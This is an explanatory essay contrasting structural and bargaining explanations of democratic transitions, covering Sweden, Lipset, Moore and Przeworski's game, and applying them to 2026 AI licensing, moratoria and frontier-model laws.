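# Structural and Bargaining Explanations of Political Transitions, Applied to AI Moratoria and Licensing

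## The dispute and the terms it uses

A democratic transition is the change from an authoritarian regime to one whose citizens choose their rulers in competitive elections. Political scientists offer two main kinds of explanation for these transitions. Structural explanations point to a society's wealth, class makeup and level of schooling, while bargaining explanations point to the deal that rulers and their opponents strike. Political scientists have debated the two for more than half a century without settling the matter. The same question can be asked about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as governments decide whether to put enforceable limits on it. Such rules might arrive because conditions favor them or because someone negotiated them.

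Sweden is one example. *Sweden's Transition to Democracy* (Rustow, 1971) describes the country at the start of the twentieth century as a stable oligarchy, with one of the most restrictive suffrage systems of any state that had a representative constitution. To vote for the lower chamber of parliament, a man needed a taxed income of 800 kronor a year or sizeable property. Campaigners circulated a mass petition, and in 1902 the Socialists called a political strike that drew as many as 116,000 workers. In 1907 parliament reached a compromise that introduced manhood suffrage for the lower chamber. The share of Swedes entitled to vote rose from 9.4% in 1908 to 19.3% in 1911, and by 1921 women had the vote too.

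Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, distinguishes a transition from liberalization, in which an authoritarian regime eases repression but stays in charge. He requires a democracy to have competitive elections as the main route to office, broad adult citizenship, and civil liberties that also protect minorities. Scholars apply such tests differently. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, report a comparison of two widely used datasets in which only 55.4% of the transitions in one also appeared in the other, even with a two-year allowance for disagreements about dates. A statistical result about transitions can therefore depend a good deal on which dataset the researcher used.

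### Two explanations

A structural explanation attributes political transitions mainly to social, economic or technical conditions that no single actor controls. The Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the Middle East, describes these conditions as relatively fixed factors that individuals and groups cannot manipulate, such as economic growth and class interests. The best-known version comes from the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who linked democracy to wealth, cities and schooling. Applied to Sweden, the account would start with manufacturing, where the proportion of Swedes employed nearly doubled between 1870 and 1900. Rising wages lifted more townspeople above the 800-kronor income threshold for voting. The electorate grew by about half between 1896 and 1908, before any reform had taken effect and without anyone deciding to expand it.

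A bargaining explanation accounts for a transition mainly by the choices and negotiations of identifiable actors. The classic version comes from Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who studied how splits inside a dictatorship open the way to talks with its opponents. In the Swedish case, this approach focuses on the leading Conservatives. Around 1900 they concluded that universal suffrage was coming whatever they did, and they began to look for what they called "guarantees". In 1907 they got one, proportional representation, which gives each party seats in line with its votes and so protected them from losing nearly all of theirs. Such a bargain is called a pact, in which each side gives up its first choice in return for guarantees. The opposite is an imposition, in which the stronger side sets the new rules without needing the other's consent. The occupying powers in West Germany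 and Japan came close to this after 1945.

Both accounts fit Sweden, which is part of the reason the dispute has lasted. A structuralist can accept that politicians had to vote for the reform, and a student of bargaining can accept that industrialization had made the campaign large. They disagree about which mattered more. If the Conservatives had been more stubborn, Sweden might have become much the same democracy a few years later, or it might have become something else, and one country's history cannot show which.

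### Where the dispute came from

American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s looked for the preconditions of stable democracy because Germany's Weimar Republic and two French republics had collapsed. They usually compared existing democracies with other countries to see what the democracies had in common. The historian-sociologist Barrington Moore instead traced democracy and dictatorship back to the class structure of the countryside a couple of centuries earlier.

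Dankwart Rustow raised the first influential objection. *Transitions to Democracy* (Rustow 1970) separates two questions, as does his study of Sweden a year later. The "functional" question is what sustains an existing democracy, and the "genetic" question is what brings one into existence. Rustow argued that his colleagues had worked almost entirely on the functional question and then written as if they had answered both. He also pointed out that a correlation between prosperity and democracy does not show which causes the other. Rich and educated citizens may make better democrats, or democratic governments may do more for growth and schools.

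The larger break came at the end of the 1970s. Adam Przeworski, a Polish political scientist who took part, described it in *Democratization Revisited* (1997), an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). Police had beaten him at a student demonstration in 1957, and he had later watched democracy fall in Chile. Schmitter telephoned him in 1978, when Schmitter and O'Donnell were setting up a project at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, on whether the authoritarian regimes of southern Europe and Latin America might liberalize or even democratize. Portugal and Greece had just become democracies and Spain was becoming one, while much of Latin America was under military rule. About forty scholars came. Przeworski was struck that nobody mentioned Lipset or Moore, although everyone there had studied them. Both were "too deterministic for our taste", he wrote. The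 participants were partisans of democracy, "at least vicariously", and wanted to know what movements could do to bring dictatorships down "rather than simply wait".

This is one man's memory, nearly twenty years later. The scholars at the Wilson Center had not refuted Lipset, but they found his question useless to people whose friends were in danger, so they asked another. Their break with structural explanation was only partial. By Przeworski's account, the group's prevailing method was itself called "historical structural" and worked from a country's economy to its interests, and from those to its alliances. Many members distrusted abstract models of strategy. The group spent much of its time sorting countries into types, and came to favor the category *ruptura pactada*, a negotiated breakthrough, because its members saw no other feasible route. Most of them were socialists of one sort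 or another, and it pained them to accept that a dictator's exit might require concessions on social and economic policy, but they accepted it because they wanted above all to stop the killing.

For a while events seemed to favour them. From the mid-1970s, democracy spread through Latin America, Eastern Europe and parts of Asia and Africa, including countries that the older theories would have ruled out. The political scientist Samuel Huntington named these transitions the Third Wave. Haggard and Kaufman describe how doubts set in by the early 2000s, as many of the later transitions, perhaps most, ended in regimes that held elections but tightly restricted the opposition. Structural theories then regained support. Haggard and Kaufman remark that "pessimism breeds structuralism", and optimism seems to have the opposite effect. Each shift in the literature followed current events at least as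 closely as it followed any decisive test.

### Onset, terms and survival

Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear what each side is trying to explain. A theory may address onset (why a regime starts to give way in a particular year), terms (what the old rulers keep and what the newcomers get), or survival (whether the new regime is still there a generation later). It can explain one of these well without helping to explain the others.

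Writers often confuse the transition to democracy with the task of keeping it. Mainwaring criticized a book for still discussing Argentina's "transition to democracy" nearly four years after an elected government had taken office. He objected that Argentina already had a democracy and its problem was to keep it, which involves different dynamics. Milan Svolik's statistical work, which Haggard and Kaufman review, gives some support for separating the two. He distinguishes democracies that run practically no risk of reverting from those that still might, and finds that the factors that make a democracy secure differ from those that bring down an insecure one.

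The terms of a transition tend to get the least attention, though in Sweden the last years of argument were about them. By then, Rustow wrote, the issue for leading Conservatives was no longer whether to accept universal suffrage "but rather on what terms". Proportional representation delayed a solid majority for the parties of the lower middle and working classes, much as its sponsors had hoped. Yet Rustow also thought that ordinary competition for swing voters would have moderated Swedish politics in the long run anyway, so proportional representation may have delayed the outcome more than it changed it. Research on other countries is no firmer. In *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, Munck and Leff argue that the way a transition happens sets a society on a path that shapes its later politics, but they concede that earlier work on the idea had been imprecise and had produced few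 conclusive findings.

The terms of a transition may not survive because of the commitment problem: a promise made today may not be in the promiser's interest to keep tomorrow. A general who hands over power in return for an amnesty has to trust people who will soon control the courts. Haggard and Kaufman observe that governments in new democracies with weak institutions are often unwilling or unable to make credible commitments to their opponents. The opponents, who expect to lose for good if they lose once, stop following the rules themselves.

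### Binding rules, licences and moratoria

People who argue about AI regulation use specialized terms loosely. Most of these terms concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use.

A rule is binding if breaking it brings a penalty that the regulated party cannot refuse. The European Union's AI Act is an example. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far it has mostly asked questions. In November it pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Firms may be more willing to answer such requests when they know that penalties can follow.

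A voluntary commitment carries no such sanction. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made in September 2026. Breaking a public promise of this kind can embarrass a company, but the promise alone does not entitle any official to fine it, and the commitment problem arises once a rival declines to slow down.

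The distinction between the two only partly matches the one between statutes and promises. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets firms design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and government bodies check the claims. The title of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) refers to this arrangement. A legislature can also pass a law that binds nobody. Another Californian law, SB 813, creates a class of accredited auditors, but as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, nothing requires a developer to hire one.

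A licensing regime forbids an activity until an authority permits it. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. California's SB 53 does not require such permission, and Moses finds no rule in the state that sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. De facto licensing means that firms must in practice obtain official approval that no law requires. Some analysts have described the release of frontier models in the United States in 2026 this way.

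A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, agreed or ordered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed one on nuclear tests from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. That moratorium was voluntary, but a legislature could order a binding one. A permanent prohibition is not a moratorium, though public debate tends to group the two together. For example, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge*).

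As of December 2026, binding rules on frontier models are in force in the European Union and parts of the United States. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), California's law took effect in January, New York's gives developers until 1 January 2027 to register, and Illinois's starts in 2027. Repeated violations of New York's law carry fines of up to $3 million. As of September, Congress had passed no comprehensive framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

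Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed further rules in November that would give the state emergency shutdown authority over AI and make outside oversight mandatory. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft from two members of the House, one from each party. Preemption is the overriding of state laws by a federal law, so the question of survival applies to AI rules as well as to new democracies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that an amending regulation adopted in May delayed the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

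The old dispute affects how people who want such rules, or want to prevent them, should direct their effort. If the structural explanation is right, effort should go into changing conditions, such as public concern or the state's technical ability to check what a model can do, and legislation will follow when conditions allow. If the bargaining explanation is right, effort should go into getting firms, legislators and rival governments to negotiate terms that each can accept. Rustow warned that the search for preconditions could slide into "resignation and quietism". Bargaining can also disappoint, as in the Third Wave, when many negotiated openings did not lead to democracy. A campaign can do some of both, but a small one cannot do much of both, and Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of fifteen people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California.

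## The structural explanation: democracy follows social and economic change

Lipset and Moore proposed quite different theories, although the scholars at the Wilson Center grouped both as determinists. Lipset compared averages across nearly fifty countries and found that the democracies were richer, more urban and better schooled. Moore followed a handful of large countries over several centuries and traced their governments to relations between landlords, peasants and townspeople. In 1992 three sociologists accepted Lipset's correlation and explained it with a class argument closer to Moore's.

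### Richer countries are more often democratic

Lipset published his argument in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the seventh most cited article in the *American Political Science Review* by the journal's own count (2006). He defined democracy as a system with regular constitutional opportunities to change the people who govern. He complained that when one political philosopher proposed a precondition for democracy, another would dispute it by naming a country that didn't fit, as if a few rich socialists showed that income has no bearing on how people vote. He wanted to compare all the available cases and treat an exception as one case among many.

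Lipset made his comparisons within two regions because political practice varied so much around the world. In Europe and the English-speaking countries, he counted a country as a stable democracy if it had been democratic without interruption since the First World War and no Fascist or Communist movement had won 20% of the vote in the previous 25 years. Thirteen countries passed, including Britain, Sweden and the United States. France, Italy and Finland failed, so he grouped them with Bulgaria and Spain. The Latin American test was looser, requiring only more or less free elections during most of the same period. Seven countries passed, including Mexico, although Lipset acknowledged that the ruling party there counted the ballots.

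He then averaged fifteen indicators of wealth, industry, education and urbanization for each group. The table gives six of them. The full set also appears in the article's Portuguese translation, *Alguns requisitos sociais da democracia* (2012).

| Average for the group | Europe and English-speaking: stable democracies | Europe and English-speaking: all others | Latin America: more democratic | Latin America: stable dictatorships |
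|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head (US$) | 695 | 308 | 171 | 119 |
| People per motor vehicle | 17 | 143 | 99 | 274 |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 205 | 58 | 25 | 10 |
| Employed men working in agriculture (%) | 21 | 41 | 52 | 67 |
| Literacy (%) | 96 | 85 | 74 | 46 |
| Living in cities of over 100,000 (%) | 28 | 16 | 22 | 12 |

In both regions, the more democratic countries were on average more developed on all fifteen indicators. Lipset admitted that the data varied widely in accuracy, and he based his argument on the size and consistency of the gaps. The groups overlapped in Europe, where the richest of the less democratic countries had an income of $482 a head and the poorest stable democracy had $420. The figures also show no single level of wealth at which democracy becomes likely everywhere. The average "less democratic" European country had nearly twice the income of the average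 "more democratic" Latin American one, partly because the test for democracy was looser in Latin America.

The European test also required a country to have stayed democratic for about forty years, so the averages are better evidence about whether democracy survives than about whether it begins. Lipset himself wrote that a richer nation had a better chance to "sustain democracy". Rustow complained that his colleagues confused the two questions, and his complaint fits these figures well. Later statistical studies tested the two questions separately.

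Schooling came closest to being a necessary condition for democracy. Among the Latin American countries where more than half the population could not read, only Brazil was in the more democratic group. In opinion surveys within countries, a person's education predicted tolerance of opponents and minorities better than income or occupation did. Yet Germany and France had been among the best-educated nations in Europe, and their schooling had not made their democracies stable.

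Wealth, industry, cities and schools rose together so closely that Lipset treated them as a single factor. The sociologist Daniel Lerner, whose work on the Middle East Lipset used, thought the order mattered, with cities coming first, then literacy, then newspapers and radio, and voting last. Egypt was twice as urban as Turkey but only half as literate, and Lerner believed Egypt's cities were full of uprooted people whom extremists could easily mobilize. Lipset found the idea promising but thought Lerner's data fell well short of establishing it.

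### From wealth to democracy

Lipset offered several mechanisms to explain the correlation, most of which concern what people come to believe and what they stand to lose. As poorer citizens earn more and feel more secure, they can think further ahead and begin to prefer gradual reform to revolution. Schooling and contact with the rest of the nation expose them to conflicting influences, which weakens their attachment to any one ideology. Growth also changes the class structure from a pyramid with a broad base of poor people to a diamond with a large middle class. Middle-class voters tend to reward moderate parties and punish extreme ones.

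Lipset argued that economic development changes the rich too. In a very poor country, the gap in living standards is so wide that the upper class needs to see the poor as innately inferior, which makes sharing power with them seem absurd. He also thought that wealth lowers the stakes of losing an election. Powerful groups will use drastic means to keep office if losing it would take away most of what they have, but they can let their opponents govern if the country is rich enough for some redistribution to make little difference. Of all his mechanisms, this one comes closest to giving someone a reason to accept democracy, and economists later built something like it into formal models that combine class interests with strategy.

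The second half of the article, which gets less attention, adds legitimacy, the belief that existing institutions are the right ones for the society. During the economic crisis of the 1930s, democracies with legitimacy survived, while those in Germany, Austria and Spain, where powerful groups had never accepted the republic, collapsed. Lipset traced legitimacy partly to how a country had dealt with its workers' demand for the vote. Southern German states granted full citizenship rights in the late nineteenth century, and socialists there were mostly reformers. Prussia withheld equal suffrage until 1918, and revolutionary Marxism persisted there, which frightened the middle classes. This account gives political decisions a larger role than Lipset's reputation suggests, but he conceded that his examples "do not explain why different countries varied" in how they handled such conflicts.

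He also did not promise that growth would bring democracy. "Democracy is not achieved by acts of will alone," he wrote, though he thought that people's actions could raise or lower its chances. He was fairly hopeful about Latin America, if its output and its middle classes kept growing. By 1978, when Schmitter telephoned Przeworski, the military ruled Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, four of the seven countries that Lipset had placed in the region's more democratic group. Two decades in one region cannot overturn a claim about averages, but they help explain the Wilson Center group's impatience with the theory.

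### Landlords, peasants and three routes to the modern world

Lipset treated Germany as an exception, an industrial and well-educated country that adverse events had pushed off course. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Moore (1966) treated it as part of a regular pattern. Germany and Japan had both industrialized successfully and ended in what he called fascism. But Russia and China were still overwhelmingly rural when Communists took power, so he doubted that industry could be the main cause of modern dictatorship and looked for the cause in the countryside.

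Moore's argument begins with Europe's lords, who needed more cash from their land as trade expanded and kings raised taxes. Many English landlords turned to commercial farming, including sheep for the wool trade. They enclosed fields and left the peasants to fend for themselves. They relied on the towns to export the wool and depended less and less on the crown, so they shared the merchants' interest in resisting royal power. Over the next two centuries, enclosure removed the peasantry from English politics almost entirely. Moore acknowledged that this was brutal, but he thought it had helped democracy.

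The Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Germany, also produced for the market, but by forcing formerly free peasants into serfdom. They exported their grain without going through the towns, which declined. Moore calls such farming "labor-repressive", meaning that landlords use political power to keep workers on the land instead of hiring them. The system needs a strong state to enforce it, which gives landlords a lasting reason to oppose political freedom.

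Moore traced three routes from these beginnings. England, France and the United States reached capitalist democracy through what he called bourgeois revolutions (the English Civil War, the French Revolution and the American Civil War). The landed upper class either joined the new commercial order, as in England, or lost its power by force. Germany and Japan modernized from above. Their merchants and manufacturers were too weak to rule, so they allied with the landlords and the crown's officials, and gave up political power in return for the freedom to make money. A short, unstable period of democracy followed, then fascism. In Russia and China the commercial classes were too weak to be even junior partners in such an alliance. A huge peasantry survived, rose against the old order and brought in communist governments, which then made the peasants their main victims.

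Writers often reduce the book to one line, "No bourgeois, no democracy." Moore did hold that democracy needed a vigorous and independent class of town dwellers. But he listed five conditions, and most of them concern the land:

- a balance between the crown and the nobility
- a turn to a suitable form of commercial farming
- a weakened landed aristocracy
- no alliance of landlords and bourgeoisie against peasants and workers
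- a revolutionary break with the past

Moore had derived the list from other countries, so he tested it on India. Independence had weakened India's landed elite, and British rule had driven many merchants into opposition when they might otherwise have allied with the landlords. The other conditions were missing. Moore thought this explained both India's democracy and its difficulties, but he added that it was not proof. His caution was sensible, because a list of five conditions can fit a mixed outcome in many ways.

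A poor country has much less hope of following the rich ones to democracy under Moore's theory than under Lipset's. Moore suspected that the English alliance of landlords and merchants could have happened only once, because England's merchants were the first of their kind and did not yet face strong rivals. Each country that modernized also changed the problem for the next, so Germany's route would hardly have been possible if England had not modernized first.

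Moore's choice of countries narrows what his theory can explain. He left out small states such as Sweden because he thought the decisive causes of their politics lay in the larger powers they depended on. That excludes most long-lived democracies. Of the thirteen on Lipset's list, Moore studied only Britain and the United States. France, his other democratic case, was in Lipset's unstable group.

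### Workers and the vote

In *Capitalist Development and Democracy*, Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens (1992) compared the histories of countries in Europe, North America, Latin America and the Caribbean to explain why development and democracy go together. Huber, Rueschemeyer and Stephens (1993) summarize the explanation in *The Impact of Economic Development on Democracy* (Evelyne Huber previously published as Evelyne Stephens). Capitalist development enlarges the working and middle classes and makes it easier for them to organize, until elites find it hard to keep them out of politics. It also weakens large landowners, the most consistent opponents of democracy.

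Growth matters because it makes unions and parties possible, whatever its effect on people's tolerance or patience. Peasants scattered across estates have great difficulty acting together, but factories and cities gather people in one place, and newspapers and railways let them coordinate with others elsewhere. The business class gets little of the credit. Huber (2019), in *Without Workers, We Wouldn’t Have Democracy*, repeats the book's line that capitalism "creates democratic pressures in spite of capitalists, not because of them".

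This contradicts the usual reading of Moore. *Contingent Democrats* (Bellin 2000) sorts scholars of western Europe into those who credit capitalists with democracy and those who credit workers. Much of the disagreement comes from how each side defines democracy. Moore meant a long struggle to restrain arbitrary rulers and give the population a share in making the rules. The definition in the 1992 book requires universal suffrage. If the event to explain is parliament's victory over the king, merchants deserve much of the credit. *Democratization and social policy development in advanced capitalist societies* (Stephens 2005) grants this but adds that the same bourgeoisie turned against further reform when its interests seemed threatened. The middle classes wavered, and workers were the most consistent supporters of votes for everyone.

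Lipset moved some way toward this view. In his 1994 revision of the article, which the National Endowment for Democracy (2020) republished in Chinese, he still credited markets and the middle class with curbing state power and promoting the rule of law. But he now wrote that it was the working class, especially in the West, that had demanded wider suffrage and rights for parties, and he cited the 1992 book.

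Besides the balance of power between classes, Rueschemeyer and colleagues considered the balance between the state and society and the balance between countries, since a powerful foreign government could undermine reformers in a weaker country. The same level of development could therefore lead to different regimes.

The structural explanation has two versions. In Lipset's, rising incomes soften attitudes and lower the stakes of politics, which makes democracy easier to keep, but Lipset names no actor who brings this about. In the class version, social and economic conditions create the actors and set their relative power. As Mazzuca (2010) describes this tradition, whether a country is a democracy or a dictatorship reflects the balance of power between its social classes. The two versions can give different forecasts for the same country. Suppose two countries have equal incomes and equally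 good schools, but in one of them large estates dominate the countryside and unions are weak. Lipset's indicators would not distinguish the two countries, but on the class account, democracy is much less likely in the one with the estates.

They also differ about countries that are already rich. Huber and Stephens returned to their book thirty years later in *Capitalism and Democracy, Revisited* (2022), a symposium in Democracy and Autocracy. They argued that stable democracy depends on dense ties linking parties and unions to the people they claim to represent, and that the erosion of those ties gives authoritarian populists an opening. A country can lose its unions without becoming poorer, so the danger would not show up in income figures.

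### Causes without causers

The main objection to structural theories is that they leave out who acts and why. In 1991, Huntington wrote of the need to move from the "causes" of democratization to its "causers". Jan Teorell develops the point in *Explaining democratization*, writing that structural theories give social and economic factors causal primacy and leave human agency unexamined. In these theories, a change in the environment leads to a change of regime through a largely mechanical process. He adds that hardly any structural theorist believes regimes really change this way, and Lipset certainly did not.

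A defender can answer that one can make a claim about averages without naming anyone. Lipset compared his correlation to the tendency of poorer people to vote for the Democrats in the United States or Labour in Britain, which is real even though many do not. This is a fair defense of the correlation, but it doesn't answer Rustow's question of which causes the other, and some older cause may have produced both. One way to tell these possibilities apart is to trace the steps by which wealth is supposed to lead to democracy, and at some point somebody has to concede power or take it. Without that step, the theory also does little to explain timing, because incomes and literacy change slowly while dictatorships often fall within months.

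The class version answers part of the objection by identifying who brings about democracy, where their strength comes from and what motivates them. Teorell counts these as real achievements. They also make the explanation easier to test against evidence than one based on softening attitudes. In a joint commentary in the Democracy and Autocracy symposium, for example, Yoshinori Nishizaki and Christopher Carothers argue that workers in East Asia have not been the most consistent supporters of democracy.

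That counterexample points to the weakest part of the reply, its assumption that a class has a settled interest in democracy. Bellin calls classes "contingent democrats" because, in her view, they are most likely to champion democracy when their economic interests conflict with the authoritarian state. A union that depends on a dictator's favor may prefer to keep the dictator. Huber and Stephens have a partial answer. They never inferred political preferences directly from economic position, and their book paid close attention to how workers in each country came to see themselves as a class and to form its demands. Teorell accepts this for workers but finds no similar account for the other classes, and no general theory of how even workers form their preferences. If the answer depends on each country's history, the theory explains past cases better than it predicts new ones.

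Some of the people who bring about democracy also belong to no economic class. Students, church leaders and human rights activists helped to lead many of the protests of the later twentieth century, and a theory built on workers and landlords does not obviously account for them. Huber and Stephens describe their work as "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age". Teorell notes that most of the case studies behind the tradition come from western Europe and Latin America.

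The deeper problem is that a class cannot negotiate. Negotiation falls to parties, unions and cabinets, whose leaders can misjudge their position or settle for less than they could have had. Gregory Luebbert, a scholar in this tradition, wrote that leadership and meaningful choice "played no role in the outcome". Few others would go that far, but Teorell finds that the tradition does not explain how organized pressure from below interacts with decisions made by elites.

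The class version explains only part of the Swedish case. It accounts well for the growth of a labor movement able to call a mass strike, and for the Conservatives' belief that they could not hold off universal suffrage. Average income does not easily explain either. But the strength of the labor movement does not explain why the settlement came in 1907, or why the Conservatives obtained proportional representation.

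## The bargaining explanation: democracy is negotiated between rulers and opponents

Scholars of bargaining try to explain the timing and terms of settlements such as Sweden's by asking what each side expected to gain by holding out, and why it settled for less. Rustow studied bargaining over whole generations, O'Donnell and Schmitter studied the few years in which a dictatorship breaks down, and Przeworski studied a single choice of allies.

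### Struggle, decision and habit

Rustow based his account of how democracies begin on a comparison of Sweden and Turkey. Its one background condition is national unity, which means that nearly all citizens accept that they belong to the same political community, so no large group is trying to leave it. They need not share a religion or like one another. Majority rule can't settle a dispute about borders, because the two sides disagree about whose votes to count. Rustow set no minimum for income, literacy or the size of the middle class.

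Once that unity exists, democracy begins with a long and serious quarrel, which Rustow likened to a family feud. A new group, such as industrial workers, organizes and challenges the people in power over something that matters to both. Neither side has to want democracy. In the decision phase, leaders who have failed to defeat each other agree to handle the quarrel through democratic institutions, sometimes as a side effect of a compromise about something else. In the habituation phase that follows, politicians who do well under the new rules come to favor them, and citizens who have seen a few disputes end peacefully begin to expect that later ones will too.

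Lipset counted tolerance among the conditions that make democracy possible, but in Rustow's sequence it can come afterwards, as a result of practice. Jörgen Hermansson, a Swedish political scientist, points out that too much confrontation makes democratization harder, and that Rustow relied on national unity to counterbalance it. Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, also calls the model "much too general and vague" to explain much, and thinks its generality helped to make it popular. The vagueness matters most in the decision phase, when leaders give up on outright victory, because the model gives no way to tell when they will do so.

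### How a dictatorship splits

O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986), in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, concentrated on that point. Schmitter recalled in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that the existing work on how democracies came into being might have filled a few shelves, and that most of it described single countries. The 1986 book's best-known claim is that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the authoritarian regime.

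The main division is between hard-liners and soft-liners. Hard-liners think authoritarian rule can and should last. Some of them only want to keep their jobs and their share of the spoils, and a government could buy them out. The core regards democracy as a disease and keeps plotting coups even after a democracy has replaced the regime. Soft-liners may have been just as willing to use repression in the early years. They change because they come to believe the regime will soon need some kind of electoral approval and can't wait too long to restore some freedoms.

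O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that dictatorships founded after 1945 were especially open to this worry. Fascist governments between the wars had presented themselves as a permanent improvement on parliaments. Later dictatorships could not, so they practiced repression while promising eventual democracy. When a ruler keeps promising elections for years, his own colleagues can cite the promise as a reason to hold them.

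A regime has the best chance of controlling an opening, and of winning votes afterwards, when the economy is growing and the opposition is quiet. But that is also when the soft-liners' colleagues see the least reason to take the risk, so many regimes put off liberalizing until a crisis has weakened them. O'Donnell and Schmitter contrast Brazil and Spain, whose rulers were relatively successful when they began liberalizing and kept a good deal of control, with Peru, Greece and Argentina around 1970, where most people inside the regime had concluded that it had failed. The opposition had more say over the new rules where rulers had lost confidence.

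Once rulers loosen control, opposition can grow faster than they intended. When a few people criticize the government and escape punishment, others decide that it is safe to join them. Hermansson uses a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter to show how sudden this can be. In a group of a hundred people, the first will protest alone, the second will join if one person is already protesting, the third if two are, and so on, until all hundred are protesting. But if the second person will join only when two others are already protesting, the protest stops at one. Hermansson suggests that the 1989 demonstrations in Leipzig and on Prague's Wenceslas Square grew in this way, which would explain why they surprised the protesters as well as the police.

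O'Donnell and Schmitter gave uncertainty a larger role than most social scientists would. Analysts of a settled regime can usually assume that they know what the army, the employers or the unions want. During a transition these groups are often divided and unsure themselves, and their leaders make hurried decisions with poor information. They are also fighting over the rules that will decide who wins later. O'Donnell and Schmitter accepted that class and the world economy matter in the long run, but argued that such conditions shape what people do much less during a transition, so luck and individual talent can settle the outcome. They thought this was more true when dictatorships end than when democracies break down, so their argument was not a general theory of regimes.

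### What each side gives in a pact

Splits and uncertainty explain why rulers might start talking to their opponents. The theory of pacts explains what they talk about. McFaul (2002), in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, sets it out clearly, although he goes on to reject much of it for the postcommunist countries. On this theory, the two sides negotiate when their power is roughly equal and neither can be sure of winning by force. O'Donnell and Schmitter define the resulting pact by three features, and McFaul explains the purpose of each:

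- The parties limit the agenda. They leave property, borders and foreign alliances alone, so that soft-liners need not fear a majority that will take everything from them.
- They share the benefits. Each side gets part of what it wants, such as an early election for the opposition or clemency for officials who abused prisoners.
- They keep outsiders away from the table, especially radicals and mass movements, whose demands might drive the soft-liners back to the hard-liners.

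The last feature is the most contentious. Terry Lynn Karl, whose work McFaul cites, wrote in 1990 that no stable democracy had come from a transition in which mass movements gained control, even briefly, over the traditional ruling classes. Several scholars have since challenged that view. Elisabeth Jean Wood, for example, traced the transitions in South Africa and El Salvador to insurgency from below.

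A pact also faces the commitment problem, since no court or outside power enforces it. Przeworski proposed that the parties trade institutions instead of policies. No party leader can guarantee next decade's tax rate, because voters may replace the leader or the leader may change course. An electoral system is harder to undo, and it affects each party's chances in every later election. Sweden's Conservatives got this kind of guarantee when they asked for proportional representation.

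Such guarantees can limit democracy. Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, observe that a pact may include nondemocratic restrictions for a time, and that even a democratic power-sharing pact can shut out new groups if it lasts too long. In *Weekly Reading Interrogations #3* (2005), the written exchanges of a graduate seminar on Przeworski's work, a student named Joseph Harris went further, arguing that a pact may remove so many choices from politics that little democracy is left. One of his teachers replied that since no third party enforces a pact, it excludes only what the participants themselves want excluded. This reply defends pacts well from the participants' point of view, but less well from that of the people they excluded from the negotiations.

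### Przeworski's game

Przeworski turned these ideas into a small game in 1991. Collier (2001) notes in *Democratic Transition* that such models group people by strategic posture, whereas older theories grouped them by class. The regime contains Hardliners and Reformers, and the opposition contains Moderates and Radicals. Hardliners and Radicals have fixed positions. Reformers and Moderates each choose an ally, and their choices produce one of four outcomes. In each cell below, the first number ranks the outcome for the Reformers and the second for the Moderates, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only the order of preference.

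| | Moderates ally with Radicals | Moderates ally with Reformers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers ally with Hardliners | Dictatorship survives in its old form (2, 1) | Dictatorship survives with concessions (4, 2) |
| Reformers ally with Moderates | Democracy without guarantees (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees (3, 3) |

The Reformers do better by staying with the Hardliners, whatever the Moderates do. If the Moderates join the Radicals, the Reformers get 2 by staying and 1 by leaving. If the Moderates approach the Reformers instead, the Reformers get 4 by staying and 3 by leaving. The Moderates can work out that the Reformers will stay, so they accept some concessions and get 2, rather than fight beside the Radicals and get 1. The result is a liberalized dictatorship, although both groups might have tolerated a democracy that gave the Reformers guarantees.

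Guarantees alone are therefore not enough. They protect the Reformers from the worst, but in this version the Reformers still prefer sharing power with the Hardliners to competing for votes. The result changes if they have political strength of their own and expect to do well in elections. They then rank democracy with guarantees first and the dictatorship with concessions second, so the 4 and the 3 in the right-hand column trade places:

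| | Moderates ally with Radicals | Moderates ally with Reformers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers ally with Hardliners | Dictatorship survives in its old form (2, 1) | Dictatorship survives with concessions (3, 2) |
| Reformers ally with Moderates | Democracy without guarantees (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees (4, 3) |

The Reformers will now leave the Hardliners, provided they can count on the Moderates. But once they leave, the Moderates could abandon them for the Radicals and get democracy without guarantees, which the Moderates prefer to democracy with guarantees. Reformers who expect this will stay with the Hardliners. If both groups choose at the same time, no pair of choices is stable, because one group or the other always wants to switch.

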